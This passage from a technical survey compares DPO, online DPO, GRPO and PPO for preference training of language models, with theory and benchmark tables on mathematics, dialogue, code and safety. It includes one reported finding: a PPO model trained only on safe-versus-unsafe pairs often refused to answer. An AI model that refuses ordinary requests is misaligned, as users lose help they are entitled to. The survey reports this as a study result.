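Lanchantin and colleagues compared these schedules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For everyday requests, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and chose the answers that their reward model scored highest and lowest. They also trained with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others in its group. The table gives accuracy on Math500, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 judged by GPT-4, and the Arena-Hard score judged by GPT-4o.

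| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and by 30 on AlpacaEval 2. The offline schedule samples its answers from the starting model, so the difference comes from training on outdated answers, not from training on another model's text. On mathematics, semi-online training, which updated the sampling model every 100 steps (s = 100), did as well as fully online training. It was too unstable on everyday requests, where 100 steps covered the whole set of prompts about three times.

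The large gap on AlpacaEval 2 may partly reflect the small number of prompts. At 32 steps per pass, the full run of 1,500 steps went through them about 47 times. Online training had new answers on each pass, while offline training reused old ones. The experiments also covered only one starting model.

Another benefit of fresh samples was that the preferred answers' log-probabilities didn't fall much during online and semi-online training on mathematics. Adding a supervised loss on those answers gave no improvement. But during online training, the policy's next-token distribution became much less varied, and answers sometimes became drastically shorter when the reference policy stayed fixed.

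Well-made fixed lists can work at least as well as answers sampled from the policy. In Blume and colleagues' tests on PerceptionLM, the caption chains scored 5.27 for relevance, and the best method using the model's own captions scored 5.13. That method sampled its captions only once, before preference training, so the result is weak evidence about online DPO.

### From ranked samples to GRPO

Online DPO and GRPO share the first two steps, sampling several answers and scoring them. GRPO then gives each answer i an advantage based on the rewards in its group:

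Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

It uses these advantages as PPO does. The table compares them with the pushes from the DPO losses at the start of training, leaving out the factor β, for four ranked answers with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Positive numbers raise an answer's log-probability.

| Place | PL-DPO | All-pairs DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
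| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −1.08 | −1.50 | −1.34 |

With these evenly spaced rewards, GRPO initially pushes the model in the same direction as all-pairs DPO, but not in the same direction as PL-DPO. As training continues, DPO's pushes weaken because the implicit rewards come to match the ranking. GRPO's pushes depend only on the rewards of the sampled answers, so it relies on clipping and a separate KL penalty to limit how much the model changes.

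When answers are simply right or wrong, the connection to pairs is exact. Suppose m answers are correct and n are wrong, and let v₊ and v₋ be the average gradients of their log-probabilities. Without clipping or the KL penalty, GRPO's update direction is

(√(mn) / (m + n)) · (v₊ − v₋)

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that this is a weighted average of the directions DPO would follow for each pair of a correct and a wrong answer. GRPO gives every pair in the group the same weight, while DPO gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the implicit reward ranks its two answers. The factor in front is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are correct, and zero when all are correct or all are wrong.

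In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this connection to reduce GRPO's groups from 16 answers to two. If one answer is correct and the other wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1. Otherwise, the pair has no effect. The smaller groups kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. The paper's subtitle, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", overstates the similarity, because GRPO's rewards come from outside the policy and its update has no implicit reward.

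de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive both methods from a single framework. They treat a batch of N attempts at a task as data and ask how the policy should change if it learns that a particular ranking or winner was observed. The objective is to maximise

E[log Φ(batch)] − N · KL(q ‖ π)

where q is the new policy, π is the old one, and Φ is the probability of the observed ranking or winner. If Φ is the Plackett-Luce probability, the attempts' scores are their log-ratios and N is two, this gives the pairwise DPO objective.

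GRPO needs a different choice of Φ, in which one winner is drawn with probability proportional to exp(G), where G is the attempt's total reward. The formula looks like the one-winner loss, but its scores are external rewards and not log-ratios. In the resulting gradient, attempt i has the coefficient

Gᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(Gⱼ)

Replacing the log-sum with the average reward gives Gᵢ − mean(G), which is GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the original coefficients are −0.74 for the successful attempt and −1.74 for the others. After the replacement they are 0.75 and −0.25.

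The new coefficients are an upper bound on the old ones, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that maximising an upper bound may not maximise the original objective. Their framework therefore relates GRPO to PL-DPO but does not make GRPO a special case of PL-DPO.

The framework also predicts how noisy rewards affect each method. GRPO averages rewards, so random noise cancels out over many samples. A ranking records only which attempt scored higher, so noise pulls every attempt's apparent value towards the average. For example, suppose rewards in the pool have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a true mean reward of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.73 beats other answers in the pool as often as a noise-free answer worth 0.5.

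Simulations of simple choice problems agreed with this. As one poor option's rewards became noisier, DPO stopped favouring the best option, whereas GRPO still found it if the learning rate was low enough. When rewards included extreme values, GRPO became unstable and the ranking methods did not. Ranking is therefore safer when a reward model occasionally gives extremely high scores, while averaging is better for ordinary noise.

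The paper's own algorithm, Follow the Winners, stores past attempts, repeatedly draws a few, and trains the policy to imitate the best. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it performed about as well as GRPO and PPO when it kept the best one or two of five. When it kept three, performance collapsed, because batches with too few successes made the policy imitate failures.

On Search-R1, a question-answering task with a search tool, Follow the Winners reached 35.5% accuracy, compared with 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. The GRPO and PPO figures came from another group's runs, so the small lead is weak evidence of an advantage. Unlike PL-DPO, Follow the Winners never directly lowers the probability of losing attempts, so these experiments don't show how PL-DPO on fresh samples would compare with GRPO.

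## When direct optimisation and PPO reach the same policy, and when they do not

DPO and RLHF with PPO share the same KL-penalised objective, so in ideal conditions they should end at the same policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves that they do if four conditions hold:

- The comparisons are unlimited and come from a reference policy that gives every answer some probability.
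- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward.
- The reward model can express that reward, and the policy can express the optimum π* for it.
- Both methods use the same β, and training finds the exact best solution at each stage.

In the proof, PPO's reward model recovers the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the policy, and PPO then finds π*. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward predicts every preference rate correctly, as the implicit reward of π* does.

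The two methods can also agree on a wrong policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) show in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions for any dataset, however small or narrow, if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy and the reinforcement learning is exact. With a reference policy, their proof also requires the policy class to contain the best unrestricted solution. Under these conditions, both methods choose from the same set of rewards to fit the same comparisons, so they make the same error if, for example, people's preferences are circular. When the reinforcement learning is exact, the policies can differ only if the methods can express different rewards or choose differently among solutions that fit the data equally well.

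### An answer that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that narrow data harms DPO more than PPO. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policies PPO would reach with the reward models that best fit the data are a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

Half of the proof follows from the closed-form optimum. The optimal policy for a best-fitting reward has that reward as its implicit reward, up to a constant, so it also minimises the DPO loss. DPO can therefore also reach any policy that PPO reaches by exploiting an error in the reward model. The other half is a counterexample with three answers and one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂.

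| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives y₁ and y₂ the probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not, so the policy can minimise it while giving probability 0.9 to y₃, an answer that nobody compared. PPO's optimal policy cannot do this, because it multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor, and the reference probability of y₃ is zero.

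The example depends on the reference policy giving y₃ a probability of zero, which DPO's theorem rules out and a language model's softmax never produces. If the reference policy instead gives y₃ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between y₁ and y₂, the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) still has a DPO loss of zero, but PPO can now reach it too. It is optimal for a reward that puts y₃ ahead of y₁ by 8.4β and y₂ infinitely far behind. The single comparison gives no information about y₃, so this reward fits the data as well as any other. When all the reference probabilities are positive, the two methods have the same set of policies, so PPO's set is no longer a proper subset of DPO's.

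The methods still differ in how they treat y₃. A reward model has to give y₃ a score. If that score equals the score of y₁, PPO's policy gives y₃ a probability of 0.002. For the probability to reach 0.9, the score must be too high by 8.4β, which is a large error at β = 1 but only 0.84 at β = 0.1. The DPO loss is the same whether the probability of y₃ is 0.002 or 0.9, so the probability that DPO gives y₃ depends on the network's shared weights, as with likelihood displacement.

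If each answer had its own logit, with no shared weights, DPO would not reach the policy in the example. Training would raise y₁'s logit, lower y₂'s by the same amount and leave y₃'s unchanged, so y₃ would become less likely. The theorem identifies the policies that minimise the loss, but it does not determine which of them gradient descent finds.

Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, using comparisons that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some uncompared answers too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. The reference probabilities were positive, so the experiment supports the weaker claim that PPO can handle gaps in the data better than DPO.

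### Coverage and fresh samples

Coverage theory asks how much of the answer space the data must include. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues argued that DPO can be sure of reaching the optimal policy only if some constant C satisfies

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every answer and every policy that the network can represent, as Gopalan and colleagues report. If the network could put nearly all its probability on any answer, C would have to be at least 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. Among the 10⁹⁴ possible answers of twenty tokens, at least one has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴ or less, so the condition is hopeless for a flexible policy.

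Online RLHF needs less coverage because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own answers, which lets it rule out policies far from the reference. In the example where the reference gives the third answer a probability of 0.001, the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) has a divergence of 5.96, while (0.998, 0, 0.002) has a divergence of 0.69. The DPO loss is zero for both policies, but adding the measured divergence to the loss distinguishes them.

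Yuda Song and colleagues proposed adding this term to DPO. According to Swamy and colleagues, it doesn't completely close the gap with online methods, so weak control over the divergence explains only part of DPO's disadvantage. Gopalan and colleagues also question the counterexample behind the coverage condition, because it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce the policy it relies on. That policy is far from the reference, even though its implicit reward is close to the true one.

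### When the policy cannot express the optimum

Full coverage is not enough if the policy is too inflexible. Gopalan and colleagues explain this geometrically. Imagine a space with one axis for each answer, so that every point assigns a reward to every answer. The implicit rewards that a policy can express form a surface in this space, with no more dimensions than the network has weights. The true reward usually lies off the surface, and DPO chooses the point r on it that minimises

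Σ n(y, y′) · KL( P*(y beats y′) ‖ P_r(y beats y′) )

Here n is the number of times the pair appears in the dataset, P* is the true preference rate and P_r is the rate r predicts. Changing which pairs people compare can therefore change the solution, even with unlimited data on every pair.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Apart from a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising A's implicit reward lowers B's. Comparisons of A with C push θ up, because A is better than C, and this makes B, the best answer, less likely. The table works through the example at β = 1.

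| Training | θ | A | B | C | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A with C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A with B | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

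When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. RLHF with an accurate reward cannot make the policy worse, since keeping the reference policy is always an option. The reference policy gives every answer a probability of one third, so poor coverage is not the cause. If the pairs were sampled from that policy, each comparison would appear equally often, and DPO would move the policy in the right direction. The serious failure therefore occurs only when the policy is inflexible and the dataset is unbalanced.

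Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number δ, which the loss adds to the implicit reward. These numbers can account for preferences that the policy cannot express. To stop them from accounting for everything, AuxDPO uses a fact about RLHF: near the reference policy, a reward affects the solution only through the average of r(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y | x). If the same average for δ is zero, adding δ to the reward doesn't change RLHF's policy. AuxDPO penalises any departure from zero:

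L = −E[ log σ( r̂_w + δ_w − r̂_l − δ_l ) ] + λ · ‖ average of δ · ∇log π_ref ‖²

In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition is δ_A = δ_B. δ_C is unconstrained, so only the comparison of A with B determines θ. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 however often each pair appears. This is half of RLHF's −1.00, because the guarantee holds for large β, where the policy stays near its reference. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives −0.050 and RLHF gives −0.053. Developers usually run DPO with a β of 0.1 or less, far below the range where the proof applies.

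In experiments, AuxDPO did better than the guarantee suggests. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.37 | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 25.37 | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |

AuxDPO also led in most tests of how well three models distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones, though IPO beat it in one test on Llama 3.2 1B. These comparisons don't include RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO comes closer to RLHF's policy.

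The geometric theory may not explain the gains either. A large network has many more weights than the dataset has answers, so the answers' gradients are probably linearly independent. In that case only δ = 0 makes the average exactly zero, and a strictly enforced penalty would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The gains would then have to come from using a finite λ, which lets the average differ from zero.

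### Weak policies and weak reward models

The comparison so far assumes that RLHF has an accurate reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also considers reward models that are too weak to represent the true reward. In its main example, answers A and B have a true reward of 1 and C has a true reward of 0, but the reward model must score C midway between A and B. It therefore cannot score both A and B above C, and the best fit to the comparisons gives all three the same score.

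The restriction can apply to the reward model's scores, the policy's log-ratios or both. These are the values of the KL-penalised objective at β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy.

| Restriction on | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward model only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a restricted policy, DPO stays at the reference because equal implicit rewards fit the comparisons best. RLHF has the correct rewards and can make C rare by concentrating on either A or B. With a restricted reward model, RLHF trains on three equal scores and stays at the reference, while DPO finds the optimum. If both the policy and the reward model are restricted, but in different ways, either method can produce the better policy.

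Fresh data can help when the policy and reward model share a restriction. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and the log-ratios of A and B may differ by at most 4. RLHF and offline DPO both reach an average reward of about 15.8, while online DPO reaches 21.0. Offline training weights the comparison of B with C as heavily as the other pairs, although it pulls the policy away from A. As A becomes common, online training mostly compares A with the others. However, in this proof online DPO gets new preference labels for its own samples, while RLHF's reward model learns only from the old labels.

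New labels may not help when only the policy is too weak. In the example where A and B tie, online DPO also stays at the reference policy, even with a sampler designed to make its gradient follow RLHF's.

The paper tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with a separate model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when only half of the policy's blocks were trainable. Online DPO won when only the reward model's last block and output layer were trainable. With neither restriction, RLHF's advantage grew as the researchers scaled the rewards from 0.4 to 4 times their normal size. In that case the two methods have the same optimum, but online DPO's gradient stays close to RLHF's only while errors in the implicit reward are small. The researchers deliberately imposed the weaknesses on models that are tiny by current standards, so the results confirm the theory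 but don't show which weakness is common in practice.

### Why the policy has the harder target

A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose each token before it knows the rest. Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn worked out in 2024 what this means for DPO. The optimal policy chooses token t with a probability proportional to

π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) · exp(q*(yₜ)/β)

For the last token, q* is the reward of the complete answer. For any earlier token, it is

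q*(yₜ) = β log E[exp(q*(next token)/β)]

where the average is over next tokens drawn from the reference policy. The value q* therefore sums up every way in which the answer might continue.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and its reward is 2 if it ends in "d" and 0 otherwise. After the first token "A", the reference policy writes "d" with probability 0.1, and after "B" with probability 0.6. At β = 1, q* is log(0.9 + 0.1e²) = 0.49 for "A" and log(0.4 + 0.6e²) = 1.58 for "B". A reward model only needs to check the last token, but the optimal policy must also raise the odds of "B" over "A" almost threefold.

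*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* concludes that a policy is more likely to be too weak for its task than a reward model of the same size is. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which fits this conclusion.

The harder target can also require more data. If only k of d features affect the reward, a reward model can make use of this sparsity, but q* also depends on the reference policy's probabilities and so may depend on all d features. For a two-token task with n comparisons, the paper proves that the reward model's squared error shrinks like (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, (k log d)/n is about 14 times smaller than d/n, ignoring constants.

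That advantage requires an estimator limited to k features, which is generally impractical to compute. For a practical estimator, the paper proves only an error bound of √(k log d/n). This is larger than d/n when n is around d² or more, the range where the lower limit for DPO holds, so the proof doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. The experiments, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, are more direct evidence. When data was scarce, GPT-2 Large learned a more accurate reward when trained as a reward model than when trained with DPO.

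### Why a reward model can help without adding information

Swamy and colleagues start from the observation that the two-stage method usually works better than direct optimisation, even when the policy and reward model are copies of one network. In that case the separate reward model seems unnecessary, because it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that trained it. Sampling new answers adds none, since the same reward model labels them.

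They studied the gap on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models and GPT-4o as the judge. They used DPO throughout to rule out differences between PPO and DPO as optimisers. The offline version trained on the original comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less of the data. They then tested several explanations.

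| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Equal numbers of gradient steps | Gap remained |
| Better control by the reference policy | Same regularisation in both versions | Gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly three times as much online data | Almost no gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Original answers from one model only | Online training still improved the offline policy |
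| Reward models generalise better | Accuracy on familiar and new answers | True, but they were already better on familiar ones |

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they could express complicated ones. The reward model therefore finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and the second stage searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies. They prove that offline training would give the same result if it searched only this smaller set, but they know of no way to impose that limit except by training a reward model first.

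If this explanation is right, online and offline training should do equally well where judging a summary is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, online training raised the offline policy's win rate by about one point at most. It gave no improvement when the goal was a high ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a human summary that the reward model is not given. On the main task, a much smaller reward model chose the best of several summaries about as well as a large one, which suggests that judging is fairly easy there.

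Coverage explains the two-word result equally well, because far fewer two-word summaries are possible and so fewer can be missing from the data. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage. In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, an implicit reward learned to recognise correct routes even though the policy never produced one, which is evidence against the idea that DPO must learn to produce good outputs before it can recognise them. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their hypothesis has the least evidence against it, and they tested it on one kind of task.

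Swamy and colleagues' account and the one based on weak policies differ on what more data would do. If the policy lacks capacity, the gap persists even with unlimited comparisons, but if judging answers is only easier to learn than writing them, the gap should eventually vanish. The gap stayed constant in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, but this doesn't settle the question because the dataset may have been too small to show a decline. The two papers also interpret one experiment differently. Swamy and colleagues stress that online training still improved the policy when all the original answers came from one model, whereas *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* cites the same result as evidence that online DPO cannot improve a weak policy much.

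### From pairs to ranked lists

The basic equivalence also holds for Plackett-Luce lists. The probability of a ranking depends only on reward differences within the list, so a reward model and PL-DPO still fit the same reward function if they can express the same rewards. The coverage problem also remains. A list of nine answers constrains more of the policy than a pair does, but the loss still does not constrain unlisted answers.

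PL-DPO also projects the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express, with weights that depend on how often each set of answers appears as a list. In the example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a full ranking always includes every pair, so no pair is compared more often than another. PL-DPO gives θ = −0.42 at β = 1 and makes the best answer more likely. In real data, a list contains only a few of the possible answers, so the choice of lists still matters. The table of weak policies and reward models is unchanged for full rankings, because A and B are interchangeable and the best fit remains a tie.

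Other results have proofs or experiments only for pairs. These include the error rates for rewards with few relevant features, the analysis of online DPO's sampler and the tests by Swamy and colleagues. AuxDPO's extra numbers could be added to the scores in the Plackett-Luce loss under the same condition, because that condition comes from the RLHF objective, not the preference model. However, Gopalan and colleagues trained only on pairs.

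## Direct optimisation and PPO in experiments and in released models

In theory, either DPO or PPO can produce the better policy, depending on the data, the networks and how well each optimiser performs. DPO beat PPO in experiments in the 2023 paper that introduced it, but researchers who tuned PPO more carefully got the opposite result in 2024. Several later studies have compared DPO with GRPO instead.

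### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, forum summaries and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their results explain why so many developers adopted the method, though they are now mainly of historical interest.

In the film-review test, GPT-2 Large had to continue IMDb reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true reward and could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference policy. They made 22 training runs, covering PPO with target divergences of 3 to 12, DPO with β from 0.05 to 5, and some simpler baselines. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. A faulty reward model can't explain why that version did worse than DPO, so PPO must have optimised the shared objective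 poorly, and better tuning might have closed the gap.

For summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures reduced the quality of PPO's summaries much more than DPO's. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

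Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points from 272 responses. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which was better, and 54% of the time when also asked which was more concise. This seven-point difference from rewording the prompt is larger than the four-point gap between the methods in the main test.

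The dialogue test had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model trained on HH-RLHF, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Instead, they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model generates 128 answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. DPO did as well or better. But best-of-128 involves no reinforcement learning, and its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model is at most log 128 − 127/128, or about 3.9. PPO can move further from the fine-tuned model to increase reward, which can make its answers better or worse, so the dialogue test provides little evidence about PPO.

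### What changed when researchers tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues suspected that weak PPO baselines had flattered DPO. They found three changes that improved PPO:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the rewards.
- Larger batches, of 512 answers by default, make the gradient less noisy than the baseline's batches of 64.
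- A moving-average reference slowly follows the policy during training. The KL penalty then restrains sudden changes more than it restrains the total distance from the starting model.

The table shows the results as these changes are added one after another. The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model that was not used in training. The APPS columns give the share of programming problems solved within five attempts, and the last column gives the share of CodeContest problems solved within 1,000 attempts. The dialogue model was Llama 2 7B and the code model was CodeLlama 34B.

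| Training | HH-RLHF dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On the APPS code benchmark, baseline PPO made the model much worse, but PPO with the three changes improved it. On dialogue, the changes raised PPO's score by only 0.012. Even baseline PPO scored higher there than DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678), so the changes do not explain PPO's lead on dialogue.

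Direct comparisons of the dialogue models showed a smaller gap. Over 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42 times, DPO's better 30 times, and the other 28 as ties. A lead of that size could be due to chance. Human raters preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29%, but to iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%. When GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers, DPO won 55% of the time and PPO 57%.

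Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. In their main table, DPO scores −2.86 for helpfulness and PPO scores 1.69, but the two models were trained on different pairs. The paper's appendix has results that allow a fairer comparison.

| Training pairs | DPO, helpfulness | DPO, safe answers | PPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe answers |
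|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Without pairs of two safe answers either | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

PPO was both safer and more helpful in the first two rows. In the third, every remaining pair contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the reward model learned only about safety and the PPO model often refused to answer. The first row understates PPO's lead because only DPO started from a model fine-tuned on the dataset's safe answers. With the same start, PPO's helpfulness rose to 4.47.

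Iterative DPO, with fresh answers labelled by a reward model, reached 99.9% safe answers after four rounds. Its helpfulness stayed low, at −2.96.

The largest differences were on code tasks, where test cases can be used to check whether a program works. PPO used the test results directly as rewards. For iterative DPO on APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem. Those that passed the tests were the winners and the rest were the losers. If none passed, a correct solution from the dataset was used as the winner.

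| Model and test | Supervised only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, APPS introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| CodeLlama 13B, APPS introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B, APPS introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B, CodeContest | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The CodeContest row uses a stricter measure than the previous table because the model may submit only ten of 1,000 programs. PPO helped more as model size grew, and it did not improve the 7-billion-parameter model.

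A model trained with ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContest dataset solved no problems, and after one pass through the data it wrote meaningless code. This looks like an extreme case of likelihood displacement, since a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem can share much of their text. But Xu and colleagues didn't track the probabilities, and they didn't try a supervised term or the DPO-Positive penalty, either of which might have prevented the collapse.

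DPO also depended far more than PPO on its starting point. On APPS, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 12.8% of problems when its reference was a model fine-tuned on similar programs, and 0.24% when its reference was the raw pretrained model. With PPO, the figures were 15.1% and 13.8%, respectively. A mismatch between the reference and the dataset harms PPO less because PPO trains on answers the model itself generates.

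The comparison is not entirely even, because DPO got less tuning than PPO. Xu and colleagues tried β from 0.05 to 0.2 for DPO, far above the 0.003 that later worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues. A smaller β might have narrowed the gap on dialogue, but it seems unlikely to have made DPO work on CodeContest, where the model had already moved much too far from working code.

### How much the algorithm matters beside the data

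A developer who switches from DPO to PPO often changes the data, the reward model and the prompts at the same time. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied these separately in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Better preference data | Up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness |
| PPO in place of DPO | Up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general |
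| Larger reward model | Up to 5 points in mathematics, little elsewhere |
| More unlabelled prompts for PPO | Smallest effect overall |

PPO performed better, but by a much smaller margin than in Xu and colleagues' code tests. A developer with poor preference data would gain more from replacing the data than from switching from DPO to PPO. The figures are the largest gains in each category, not averages, so they can't simply be added or ranked. In mathematics, for example, a better reward model could improve results more than the switch to PPO did.

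Ivison and colleagues found that a larger reward model clearly helped only in mathematics. This does not fit easily with the theory that PPO's advantage comes from having a separate and accurate reward model, since a larger one should then help on most tasks. Perhaps the smaller reward model was already good enough for the other tasks, or perhaps the policies could not use finer distinctions between answers.

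### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent test, compared 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with more than 3,500 training runs on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF. DPO, IPO, GRPO, the simpler policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and training on the best of several samples did best, while PPO ranked below DPO.

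This doesn't overturn Xu and colleagues' result, because the DPO tested here was online, meaning it collected new preferences as it trained. PPO's tuning was also limited. Each algorithm was tuned by trying three values for each of three settings, which did not include batch size, even though it had mattered so much for PPO on code. The evaluation was also noisy. A larger Gemma model judged responses to 200 prompts per algorithm, and Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of 70% would be measured as 58%.

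Much of the other recent work replaces PPO with GRPO, a reasonable substitute at least on reasoning tasks. *AgentArk* (2026), a study on training one model to reproduce the reasoning of several cooperating ones, used the same reward models with both algorithms. Accuracy under PPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.7 points in eight comparisons, with PPO slightly ahead in most.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO on Qwen 2.5 models, using the same code and data pipeline for every method. The models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions, DPO used pairs of the model's own answers, and GRPO sampled four fresh answers to each problem. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set not used in training.

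| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | – |
| Supervised | 34.0% | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | 26.6% |

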